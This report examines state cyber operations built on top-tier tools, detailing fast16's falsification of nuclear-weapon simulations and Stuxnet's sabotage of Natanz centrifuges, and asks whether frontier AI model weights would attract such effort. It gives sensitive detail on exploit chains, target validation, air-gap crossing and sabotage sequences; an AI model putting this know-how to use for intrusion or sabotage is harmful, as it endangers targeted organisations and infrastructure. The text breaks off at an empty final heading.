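# State cyber operations that used top-tier tools, and whether AI model weights would attract them

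## What it means for a state to spend a cyber capability

A cyber capability is the software, access and expertise that let an organisation break into someone else's computers. States use these capabilities mostly for espionage, which means copying messages, files and passwords, and more rarely for sabotage, which means damaging data or machinery. Most intrusions don't require advanced tools, since a deceptive email or a computer that nobody has updated is often enough. A few operations have relied on top-tier tools, meaning tools that only a handful of organisations could have built at the time.

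Researchers have published detailed analyses of several of these, including fast16, malware that falsified engineering simulations; Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz; the spying tools of a group that researchers call the Equation Group; FORCEDENTRY, an iPhone exploit that a private company sold to governments; and Operation Triangulation, an attack on iPhones at the Russian security company Kaspersky.

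In each case, a state decided to spend a tool, which means using it in an operation and accepting the risk that someone will discover it and it will stop working. Software can be copied freely, so using a tool does not consume it, but a single discovery can disable every copy at once. Firing a missile, by contrast, uses up that missile but leaves the rest of the stock working.

### How an attack on a defended device proceeds

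An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make it do what the attacker wants. Infecting a modern phone usually takes more than one. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a study of the companies that sell spyware to governments, divides an infection into five steps: delivering the attack to the victim, exploiting the device, installing the spyware, collecting data, and exfiltrating it (copying it out to the attacker).

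The difficulty lies mostly in exploitation. If the attacker enters through the web browser, a first exploit lets them run code on the phone, but only inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a compromise from spreading to the rest of the device. Phones sandbox every application; without this barrier, as Google points out, any downloaded game could read all of the owner's messages. A second exploit breaks out of the sandbox. A third gives the attacker full privileges, typically by taking control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Only then can the attacker install an implant without any prompt that might alert the owner. An implant is malicious software that stays on the device to spy on it or control it. A sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of defence is called an exploit chain, and according to Google, a chain often includes three or four zero-days.

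Some implants sit below the operating system in firmware, the software built into hardware components such as hard drives. Sabotage can also require reaching devices other than ordinary computers. Stuxnet, for example, had to reach programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machines such as pumps and motors.

A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about and has not patched, or an exploit for such a flaw. In October 2021 Google detected an attack on a fully updated Samsung phone running the latest version of Chrome. According to Google's *Protecting Android users from 0-Day attacks*, the exploit chain contained two zero-days, one in Chrome and one in the kernel. Zero-days are valuable, but using one does not by itself make a tool top-tier. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited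 in 2025 and linked nine of them to groups that were after money.

A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim. In 2017, Santiago Aguirre, who directs a human rights organisation in Mexico City, learned that attackers had sent him text messages with malicious links, written to look as though they came from people he might help. Those messages worked only if he opened the links, but when attackers infected his phone again in 2022, he did not have to do anything.

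An air gap separates a computer network from the internet and all other networks. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco that spread to 30,000 workstations but did not harm the company's critical infrastructure, because those systems ran on isolated networks. To cross an air gap, an attacker needs something or someone to carry the code, and one of the ways Stuxnet did this was by flash drive.

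A validator is a small first-stage program that checks whether a machine is the intended target before the attacker sends better tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used such programs, according to documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Tor* describes two basic NSA payloads that collected an infected computer's configuration and location so that an analyst could decide what to install next. Commercial vendors build a similar check into their servers. Google's *New details on commercial spyware vendor Variston* describes a setting named "targetValidator", which held the customer's rules for deciding which visitors to attack. Other settings limited how many times the server would hand out the exploit and set a date after which it would stop. Validators and these server settings reduce the number of machines on which a defender might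 find the better tools.

### What a state can lose

A cyber tool can remain useful for a while after it is discovered. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, dispute the common view that a cyberweapon works only once. The target must detect the attack, find the flaw, take the code apart to work out how to recognise it, and then write and distribute a patch. A validator or a self-deleting implant delays detection. Once a laboratory has captured a sample, though, the remaining work mostly takes effort, and the state stands to lose three separate things.

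The first thing a state loses is the exploit, when the software's maker patches the flaw. An agency with others in stock can replace it. In one case from the Snowden documents, the NSA had been attacking users of Tor, an anonymity network, through a flaw in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed the faulty component without knowing about the attack. The NSA was confident, according to its documents, that it would find a replacement, and its system let operators swap exploits for this purpose. The state with the most exploits suffers least from losing any one of them, which fits Smeets's argument in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers.

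The method behind the exploit, a general way of getting past a defence, is harder to replace, and many exploits may depend on it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which describes a protection the company introduced in 2025, puts the cost of the exploit chains in commercial spyware at millions of dollars. According to SecurityWeek, the protection should prevent attackers from reviving a broken chain by swapping one bug for another, because it blocks the techniques that the bugs are used for. If a manufacturer learns from a state's tool how to build such a defence, the state may also lose tools that nobody has yet found.

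A state that spends a capability can also lose the secrecy of the operation. A captured sample shows what the attacker was after, and it can connect cases that looked unrelated. Google's *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* describes an iPhone exploit chain that bypassed one of Apple's protections with the same technique as exploits from another spyware company, Cytrox, and even had a function of the same name. Researchers who know one such sample can search for similar ones, so a single careless use may expose operations elsewhere that had gone undetected. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses whether US agencies should report flaws to manufacturers, also treats the operational secrets revealed by disclosure as a loss separate from the labour that went into the exploit.

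### When the risk is worth taking

Axelrod and Iliev, both at the University of Michigan, put this trade-off into a small model. They describe a tool by two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the tool still works next year if the state uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it still works next year if the state leaves it alone. The state knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later, so its best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the tool only when the stakes, s, reach it. The value of the tool is then

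V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ (1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)),

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G(T) is the average gain when they do, and w is a discount factor, because a gain next year is worth less than a gain now.

Their worked example sets each year's stakes by the roll of a die, with w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. If Persistence is only 0.1, the state should use the tool whatever the roll, since it will probably be worthless next year. If Persistence is 1, the state should wait for a 4 or higher. Stakes in international affairs are more skewed than die rolls, so the model also allows payoffs that double with each face (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), which raises the best threshold from 4 to 5. A state with a durable tool that is easy to notice in use should therefore keep it for rare, very high-stakes targets.

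The model is more useful for showing which way a factor pushes the decision than for calculating exact values, because some of its quantities are difficult to measure. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative with fewer of these quantities. There is some data on Persistence. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined exploits built by a private research group and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average, according to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017). About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, and no pattern showed in advance which would last, The Intercept (2017) reports. According to CyberScoop, other people had found only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile after one year and 40 per cent after 14 years. If the risk of losing an exploit were the same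 every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a Persistence of about 0.86, which is high enough to favour waiting.

Those data stop in 2016 and come from one group's collection. AI may have changed the odds since then. In 2026 Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A report quoted on Schneier on Security (2026) describes a small team that used AI to build a working kernel exploit for Apple's M5 computers in under a week, despite the new protection. That exploit is only one link in an attack chain, and it targets a Mac. If flaws become quicker to find, stockpiled tools will expire sooner, and under the model it is then best to use them earlier and on less important targets. Replacements would also be cheaper.

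The Snowden documents show how the NSA decided which exploits to risk on which targets. NSA servers codenamed FoxAcid chose an attack for each target automatically, under rules described in Schneier on Security's *How the NSA Thinks About Secrecy and Risk*. A high-value target might receive a rare zero-day, but the system might hold it back if the target was technically sophisticated, because the chance of discovery was too great. A target that was both unimportant and sophisticated might get only an exploit for a publicly known flaw. Operators also followed a flowchart showing when to stop, for example if they met security software or anything odd. Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who reported on the documents, thought the agency was good at judging whether a target would notice an operation but poor at judging the consequences if it became front-page news.

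### How operations become public

Sometimes the victim notices the attack. Julia Gavarrete, a reporter at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, saw her phone overheat and its apps open and close by themselves. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then found traces of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the phone. Later analysis showed that a colleague's phone had infections lasting 269 days. A manufacturer may also notice first. Aguirre learned of the 2022 attack on his phone from an automatic alert that Apple sent on Christmas Eve.

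In other cases a security laboratory catches the code as it runs, though often only part of it. In one of the 2021 attacks that Google analysed, its researchers saw one exploit escape the sandbox and download a second to install the implant, but they never obtained the second. Tools and documents also leak. In the year before RAND's study, WikiLeaks and a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers published material that drew attention to US stockpiles of zero-days. Officials also sometimes talk to journalists, usually anonymously.

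All these routes depend on something going wrong for the attacker. Operations that worked, deleted their traces and never leaked are absent from the public record, so the known cases may understate how often states use such tools and how good the best ones are.

### What attribution rests on

Identifying the state behind an operation is a further problem. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three findings that news reports tend to merge: which machine the attack came from, which person was at the keyboard, and which adversary was ultimately responsible. An investigator can have a good deal of evidence and still not know which adversary was responsible. Galina Timchenko, who runs the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, knows that Pegasus was on her phone in February 2023 and which company makes it, but it remains unclear which of the company's government customers was responsible.

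The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how US investigators attribute cyberattacks. They study the attacker's techniques, the malware and the servers that controlled it, consider who would have wanted to attack the victim, and compare their findings with intelligence and outside research. High confidence means they see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but leaves room for alternatives, and low confidence means significant information is missing.

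The same report ranks public claims by authority. Court findings come highest, followed by indictments and official statements. Security companies come next. They usually publish evidence but lack access to classified intelligence, and they generally prefer to attribute an attack to a codenamed group, such as "Equation Group", rather than to a country. News stories that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still, because outsiders can't check them.

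Technical evidence can also fail to identify an attacker. Developers try to remove identifying details from their code, and different groups sometimes use the same exploits, so a shared exploit does not prove a shared operator. Google's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes a group that Google links, with moderate confidence, to the Russian government. The group used exploits identical or strikingly similar to those of two spyware companies, after patches were available. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

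### Two questions

The cases bear on two questions. The first is how many zero-days the most capable states will use against a single target, how much work they will do on its particular equipment, and how much risk of exposure they will accept. The second is whether the weights of a frontier AI model would attract that level of effort and risk. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever has the file can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

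None of the five cases involved an AI company, so they can show only by analogy whether model weights would attract top-tier tools. A state's decision to use such a tool would depend on whether it needed one, as well as on the value of the weights. Axelrod and Iliev observe that the Chinese army's espionage against American firms often continued despite being discovered, because many of the victims had not patched publicly known flaws. A state that could copy a model's weights by such ordinary means, or through an employee, would have no reason to spend a top-tier tool on them, however much it wanted them.

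## fast16: malware that falsified engineering simulations

fast16 is a sabotage tool from 2005 that made engineering software on Windows computers give false results. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade first described it publicly in April 2026, in SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), a report that the American security company published. fast16 spread by ordinary means, and the published analyses do not mention a zero-day. It counts as a top-tier tool because of what its developers had to know. They had studied several versions of specialised simulation programs closely enough to alter one kind of calculation and leave the rest alone.

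### How the researchers identified it

The name fast16 appeared in public in April 2017, nine years before anyone explained it. The Shadow Brokers had published stolen NSA material that included a list of drivers, which are programs that run inside the kernel. NSA operators consulted the list when they broke into a computer and found signs that another state's hackers were already there. The list labeled some drivers as friendly and included instructions to pull back if operators saw others. The entry for fast16 read, "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include the driver itself.

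SentinelOne says its researchers found fast16 while looking for the earliest Windows malware with a built-in interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language. They knew that several advanced spying tools, such as Flame, were designed this way. In collections of malware from the mid-2000s, they found svcmgmt.exe, which looked like a routine Windows service. It contained a Lua interpreter and a file path, left over from the developers' build process, that ended in "fast16.pdb". That path led them to a driver named fast16.sys and to the entry in the NSA list.

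Journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026) gives the events in a different order. In her account, Guerrero-Saade noticed the name in the leak, found the sample in 2019 and could not work out what it did for years, until he and Kamluk analysed it with AI. In October 2017, someone had uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus products. Even in 2026, only one of those products flagged it, with limited confidence.

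The driver has a build date of 19 July 2005, and svcmgmt.exe has one of 30 August 2005. Developers can falsify such dates, but other details fit the period. The spreading code was written for Windows 2000 and XP, and the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later. So by 2026, discovery could no longer deprive the makers of a useful tool, but it could still expose the operation.

### How it spread and what it changed

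The main program, svcmgmt.exe, is a carrier for an encrypted Lua script, a small helper that reports new network connections, and the driver that falsifies the simulations. The script contains the settings and controls what the carrier does, so the developers could adapt fast16 to a new site without rebuilding the carrier.

On a new computer the carrier first looks for traces of 18 security products, mostly firewalls, and normally does not install itself if it finds one. Otherwise it installs itself as a Windows service and, if its settings call for it, adds the driver. It then uses Windows' administrative functions to search the network for other computers, copy itself to them over file shares and start the copies remotely. After a pause it searches again. SentinelOne found that this method relied on default or weak administrator passwords, while Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) describes the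 carrier using the credentials of whoever was logged on.

fast16 checks each address and copies itself only to machines on the local network, whereas many worms of the early 2000s spread as far as they could. This limit made it less likely that an outsider would find a copy. How the attackers reached the first computer on a site remains unknown.

The driver loads early, alongside the disk drivers, and places itself between stored files and the rest of Windows, so it can change a program while Windows is reading it from disk. It waits until the desktop has loaded, then examines only .exe files that contain a mark left by Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program. The developers evidently knew which compiler their target's makers had used.

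The driver compares each such file with 101 rules. Each rule describes a short sequence of machine instructions, with blanks where versions may differ, and what to do when the driver finds that sequence. Most of the rules redirect the program. One inserted block is a long calculation that scales the program's numbers. The driver makes these changes in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged, so reinstalling the software would not have helped.

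### Which simulations it targeted

To find out what the rules were meant for, SentinelOne turned them into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Only a handful of files matched two or more patterns. From these, SentinelOne named three candidates: LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates events such as car crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water. It asked other researchers for help.

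That caution was sensible, because every dated PKPM file on SentinelOne's list dates from after fast16, one from as late as 2014. The developers of fast16 may have had earlier versions of PKPM, but they cannot have worked from the listed files, so a match shows only that a program contains similar code.

In May 2026 researchers at Symantec, another security company, worked out what the inserted code did. They confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and also identified AUTODYN, a program for similar simulations. In both programs, the code tampers with a simulation only if the user has chosen one of a few mathematical models for high explosives. The tampering begins once certain values in the simulation have reached five times their starting level and the simulated material has then reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium can reach that density only under the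 shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze the core.

When all the conditions hold, the code lowers the pressures the program calculates, and the reduction grows as the density rises. In LS-DYNA, the pressure would fall to 1 per cent of its true value at 60 grams per cubic centimetre, though a simulation may not reach that density. In AUTODYN, it would fall to between 8 and 42 per cent of its true value, depending on the version. Symantec also found a simpler routine that cuts output values to a tenth when an input lies between 30 and 65.

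The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the two programs. If the groups appear in the order they were added, the developers wrote one for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers, puzzled by their results, had gone back to the older software and that the attackers followed them. Zero Day suggests that intelligence may have reached the developers each time the engineers changed versions. This would make fast16 a long operation with a continuing source of information about one group of users. The analyses don't estimate its cost, but Vikram Thakur, Symantec's technical director, called the expertise and human effort "massive".

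### Why the cause was hard to find

An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer at an infected site would have gotten the same error, because fast16 had copied itself across the network. SentinelOne points out that a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. A computer at the same site that ran one of the 18 security products might also have given the right answer, since fast16 normally stayed off such computers.

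Testing the software on a familiar problem wouldn't have revealed the tampering either, because it would have given correct results for a car crash or for an explosives simulation that stayed below the density threshold.

Engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5 per cent unusual, David Albright told Zero Day. Albright is a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, which advised Symantec. If the reduction in LS-DYNA is linear, it passes 5 per cent at about 31.5 grams per cubic centimetre and reaches about 10 per cent at 33, so the tampering would have become easier to notice as the simulated density rose further above the threshold.

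Symantec is less sure that the engineers saw nothing wrong. The code changes single output values without adjusting the values that depend on them, so an expert might have noticed the inconsistency. A return to older software would also suggest that the engineers noticed a problem. But they could have known that the results were wrong without knowing why. Thakur notes that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005, and an engineer would have had reason to suspect the software version or the design before sabotage.

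It is also uncertain what the engineers would have concluded from the false figures. According to Zero Day, the low pressures would have convinced them that a workable design had failed, and they would have wasted time correcting it. In Symantec's test, the altered LS-DYNA showed the material compressing more than it should have. Symantec says the tampering could have made good designs look bad, made bad designs look good or simply produced odd numbers, but thinks any of these outcomes would have delayed the construction of a weapon.

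### Corrupting a calculation as sabotage

fast16 left the software running and corrupted the information people used to make decisions, whereas most sabotage stops a system from working. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy treats such corruption as a separate form of attack, which it calls "inaccuracy", and argues that it could work in almost any field that relies on simulation. In Antiy's example, a bridge's designers trust a false stress calculation. The bridge fails years later, and investigators look at the materials and the designers' competence long before they think of malware.

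SentinelOne had also suggested that fast16 might contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts that its errors would have reached real equipment. He expects that engineers would have seen repeated simulations fail, argued about the reasons and lost confidence in their designs. Symantec's findings support his view, because the tampering applied only to a narrow class of nuclear weapons simulations and not to the design of bridges or dams. The method resembles that of Stuxnet, which showed operators normal readings while it damaged their machines, except that fast16 reported problems that may not have existed.

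### Who made it, and against whom

The code is good evidence of roughly when the developers built fast16, which two programs it alters, and under what conditions it alters them. All claims about who made it and who its victims were are inferences.

State authorship is the safest of these inferences, since few others would have had the knowledge or a reason to use it this way. SentinelOne also reports that the files contain markers from version-control software of the 1970s and 1980s. Such markers are rare in Windows code, and SentinelOne associates them with older, high-security Unix systems in government or military work. This is only weak evidence of state authorship, because programmers elsewhere could have had the same habits.

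The NSA list is the main evidence of which state made fast16. It shows that the agency knew the name and did not want its operators to worry about it, which is consistent with the tool belonging to the United States or an ally. Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. Symantec does not name a country.

The case for Iran as the target is circumstantial. According to Albright, academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. He also cites the date, the access the developers needed and the focus on uranium, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. But a 2007 US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the surviving copy of fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks that a much smaller programme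 continued with computer simulations and without physical tests. If he is right, the engineers had no experiments to check the false figures against, which would have made the simulations an unusually good target. If Iran had stopped, there would have been little to sabotage. On the scale that US investigators use for attribution, this looks like moderate confidence at best.

Nobody has publicly identified a victim either. Zetter takes the entry in the NSA list as a sign that the attackers actually used fast16, and the support for so many software versions also suggests this. It is not known how much delay the malware caused, if any. Some commentary has gone further than the evidence. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) stated on 30 April, about two weeks before Symantec published its analysis, that fast16 "was deployed against Iran".

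### Antiy's criticism

Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but correctly disputes the claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. That figure compares the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet was discovered. Antiy points out that preparations for Stuxnet had begun by 2005. Zero Day makes the same correction and calls the two tools contemporaneous, with Stuxnet reaching Iranian computers in 2007.

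Antiy also accuses SentinelOne of psychological warfare. SentinelOne presented its findings at a conference in Singapore while the United States and Israel were in open confrontation with Iran, and Antiy believes the purpose was to intimidate America's opponents with a display of American abilities. It cites SentinelOne's government contracts and its executives' ties to US security bodies. It objects that the report mentions Iran's suspected breaches of the nuclear agreement but does not discuss whether the sabotage was lawful. This evidence shows a possible motive, but not that anyone chose the date for that reason. Antiy acknowledges its own political position, and it states as fact that the US government was behind fast16, which SentinelOne did not. Antiy's technical account predates Symantec's analysis. It treats all three candidate programs as targets and describes errors in the fifth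 or sixth digit, far smaller than those Symantec found.

Publication may have had some of the effect that Antiy describes, whatever SentinelOne intended. Zetter argues that Stuxnet kept harming Iran's programme after its discovery, because engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever equipment misbehaved, and she expects the same of fast16. A state may therefore still gain something when such an operation is exposed.

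## Stuxnet: sabotage of the enrichment plant at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware designed to take control of machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and strain or break its centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers have analysed two generations of it. Stuxnet 0.5, which was in development by November 2005, closed valves in the plant's piping. The 1.x versions, which date from June 2009 to April 2010, changed the speed of the motors that turn the centrifuges. A Belarusian security company found a 1.x version in June 2010. Someone had uploaded Stuxnet 0.5 to VirusTotal in November 2007, but nobody recognised it until the later versions were famous.

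### Why centrifuges break

Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into tall cylinders whose rotors spin faster than sound. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward the wall, so the gas near the centre holds a little more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes enriched gas forward and depleted gas back. At Natanz a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Speed matters because a faster rotor presses the gas harder against its wall, and because a rotor vibrates dangerously at certain speeds that it must pass through while speeding up or slowing down. Pressure also matters, because centrifuges run close to a vacuum. Extra gas puts more stress on the rotor,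 and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibars, a tenth of normal air pressure.

Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was fragile even without sabotage. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces it to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Ralph Langner is a German specialist in industrial control systems whose team spent three years analyzing Stuxnet's code, according to his website. He explains that Iran made up for the IR-1's unreliability by producing centrifuges faster than they broke and by building a protection system that could close valves around a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. If too many centrifuges in one stage shut off and the pressure rose, an exhaust valve let gas out. Operators at Natanz were therefore used to seeing centrifuges fail, which made the plant a good place to hide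 sabotage.

### The attack on the valves

Stuxnet 0.5 targeted the protection system. It infected Windows computers running Step 7, the Siemens software for programming the company's programmable logic controllers, and from there put its own code on the protection system's controller.

Before attacking, Stuxnet checked that it had reached the right plant. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues (2013), in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report for Symantec, found that the code read the labels that engineers give to every valve and sensor a controller manages. It looked for modules named A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades in each module and 164 centrifuges in each cascade, arranged in 15 stages of particular sizes. Published descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28 and the same arrangement of stages. The code then scored the cascades by their configuration and chose the six with the highest scores.

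The attack went through several steps:

1. The code waited, for about 30 days, until the cascades were running steadily.
2. It recorded the plant's sensor readings for 21 seconds, and replayed this recording for as long as the attack lasted.
3. It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade. Those at both ends closed completely and those where the gas enters stayed open, so gas kept flowing in with almost no way out.
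4. It waited for the pressure to rise to more than five times the expected level, or for a time limit of about two hours.
5. It opened most of the other valves, blocked any changes for about seven minutes and then reset itself.

McDonald and colleagues think that pressure at this level could have done significant damage and even turned the gas solid. Langner believes the attackers took care to avoid solidifying the gas, which he argues would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and let Iranian engineers find the cause fairly easily. Because the code monitored the pressures and the condition of the centrifuges so closely, he thinks it was meant to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) also suggests that the attack could have damaged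 many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious, although it could not explain why the code targeted only a third of a module's cascades. Nobody outside Iran knows whether this attack ever worked.

### The attack on the motors

The 1.x versions targeted a smaller Siemens controller instead of the valves. In Langner's reconstruction, this controller set the speed of all 164 motors in a cascade. It did this through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set a motor's speed by the frequency of the current they send it. At 1,000 hertz (Hz), these centrifuges turn about 1,000 times a second.

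The later versions also checked for their target, but identified it by its equipment. According to Symantec's 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, the code attacked only if it found at least 33 frequency converters made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, Vacon in Finland, or both. It also expected the motors to be running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz.

After monitoring normal operation for about 13 days, the code set the maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, in a 50-minute attack, it set the frequency to 2 Hz, which would nearly stop the rotors, and then to 1,064 Hz. It kept alternating the two attacks about every 27 days.

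These numbers fit the IR-1 closely. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who put its nominal frequency at 1,064 or 1,065 Hz. At 1,410 Hz the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium tube's limit is about 440 to 450. But at the acceleration the code ordered, the motors would have reached only 1,324 to 1,381 Hz in 15 minutes. That might still have broken a rotor, because it may be above a speed at which the rotor bends and vibrates. The second attack would not have stopped the rotors, since they might have slowed by less than 200 Hz before it ended.

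The code also did nothing to stop the protection system from isolating broken centrifuges. Langner points out that disabling that system would have required only a small part of the earlier attack code, which he takes as further evidence that the attackers did not want to destroy everything at once.

The case that the motor attack was aimed at Natanz has one gap. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used converters from either manufacturer, because Iran had never told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which converters it had. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about the plant than the inspectors did. The later discovery of Stuxnet 0.5, with its list of module names, made the identification of Natanz much more secure.

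### What the operators saw

Both generations replaced a file that Step 7 uses to communicate with the controller. An engineer who read back the program on an infected controller would have seen a clean copy, because Stuxnet removed its own code from the data sent back. During the motor attack, it also suspended the controller's normal program, including a part that Symantec thought might shut the plant down safely in an emergency. Operators who noticed the problem might therefore have been unable to stop it.

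Analysts disagree about how the speed readings stayed normal. Symantec describes the code recording the earlier frequencies and playing them back to the monitoring software, much as Stuxnet 0.5 replayed its 21 seconds of sensor data. Langner says that only the valve attack used a recording. In his account, the code suspended the controller's normal program, which froze the values in its memory. The frozen values looked right because the rotors are supposed to turn at a constant speed. In both accounts, a screen connected to an infected controller would have shown nothing unusual. Even so, Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

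### How it crossed the air gap

An air gap protected the control systems at Natanz, but engineers often program controllers from laptops and move files between computers on flash drives. Stuxnet infected a computer outside the plant and copied itself to flash drives plugged into that computer. When someone took an infected drive or laptop into the plant, Stuxnet could reach a computer used to program the controllers.

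The attackers could not send Stuxnet commands once it was inside the plant, so it carried everything it needed for the sabotage. If someone later brought in a newer version, that version spread to the other infected computers on the same network.

Stuxnet 0.5 relied on a narrow version of this route, spreading only through infected Step 7 project files that engineers would carry on a drive or send to one another. Opening one on a computer with Step 7 infected the computer through a flaw in the Siemens software. Langner says that the infected project looked legitimate or, at worst, pirated. The 1.x versions could also infect Windows computers without Siemens software, and he suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the plant's systems.

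Each copy of the 1.x versions recorded the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could use 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten first infections, which took place at five organisations between June 2009 and May 2010. All five had a presence in Iran, and the attackers hit one of them three times. In one case, the same flash drive apparently infected three computers. If the computers' clocks were right, one infection took place only 12 hours after the developers compiled the program, so the attackers may already have had a way into that organisation.

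Symantec did not name the five. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* (2014), an excerpt from Zetter's book, identifies four of them as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group and a company listed in the records as CGJ, probably Control Gostar Jahed. All four worked in industrial control or processing. Zetter thinks the attackers chose them because they were contractors with some connection to Natanz, but she does not establish which of them carried Stuxnet into the plant.

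An engineer at Neda, one of the victims, came close to finding Stuxnet in July 2009. He wrote on a Siemens forum that the company's computers were all showing the same error in a Step 7 file. The problem spread through flash drives but not CDs or DVDs, and he suspected a virus. His antivirus software found nothing, and the discussion ended without an answer, almost a year before Stuxnet became public.

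Stuxnet spread well beyond the five organisations. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had observed infections in more than 155 countries. The count covers only computers that could reach the attackers' servers over the internet, so it misses fully isolated ones. The developers had set some limits on its spread. For example, Stuxnet deleted itself from a flash drive after infecting three computers, and it was due to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

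Langner thinks Natanz contractors carried Stuxnet to their other clients, and that it spread abroad through remote connections between company networks. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from the plant, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and could not infect a laptop.

### The four Windows zero-days and the stolen certificates

Stuxnet is famous for using four Windows zero-days. Two helped it spread, and two gave it administrator rights on computers where it had only ordinary user rights.

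| Flaw in | What the exploit did | First used in |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut files | Started Stuxnet when a user merely viewed the contents of an infected flash drive | March 2010 version |
| Print spooler, which manages printing | Copied Stuxnet to other computers on the local network | June 2009 version |
| Keyboard layouts | Gave it administrator rights on Windows 2000 and XP | March 2010 version |
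| Task Scheduler, which starts programs at set times | Gave it administrator rights on Windows Vista, 7 and Server 2008 R2 | March 2010 version |

The four flaws were not all completely secret. The security magazine Hakin9 published the print spooler flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010. Symantec later found that another piece of malware had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008. Fanny, a worm from the Equation Group, also used two of Stuxnet's Windows exploits before Stuxnet did.

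The sabotage may not have required most of Stuxnet's zero-days. The June 2009 version relied on the print spooler flaw, a Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a flash drive, and several flaws that Microsoft had already patched. It contained none of the other three zero-days. The centrifuge losses that analysts attribute to Stuxnet took place in late 2009 or early 2010, so if Stuxnet caused them, it did so before the attackers added those three. Stuxnet also didn't need a zero-day on the controllers. Langner says that it used normal product features there, which a manufacturer cannot simply patch.

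The attackers also signed Stuxnet's drivers with digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Windows uses such signatures to confirm which company a piece of software came from. Symantec noted that the two companies had premises close together and suggested that someone might have broken in and stolen the certificates. On 16 July 2010 the issuer revoked Realtek's certificate. A day later the security company ESET found a driver with JMicron's signature.

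### How it became public

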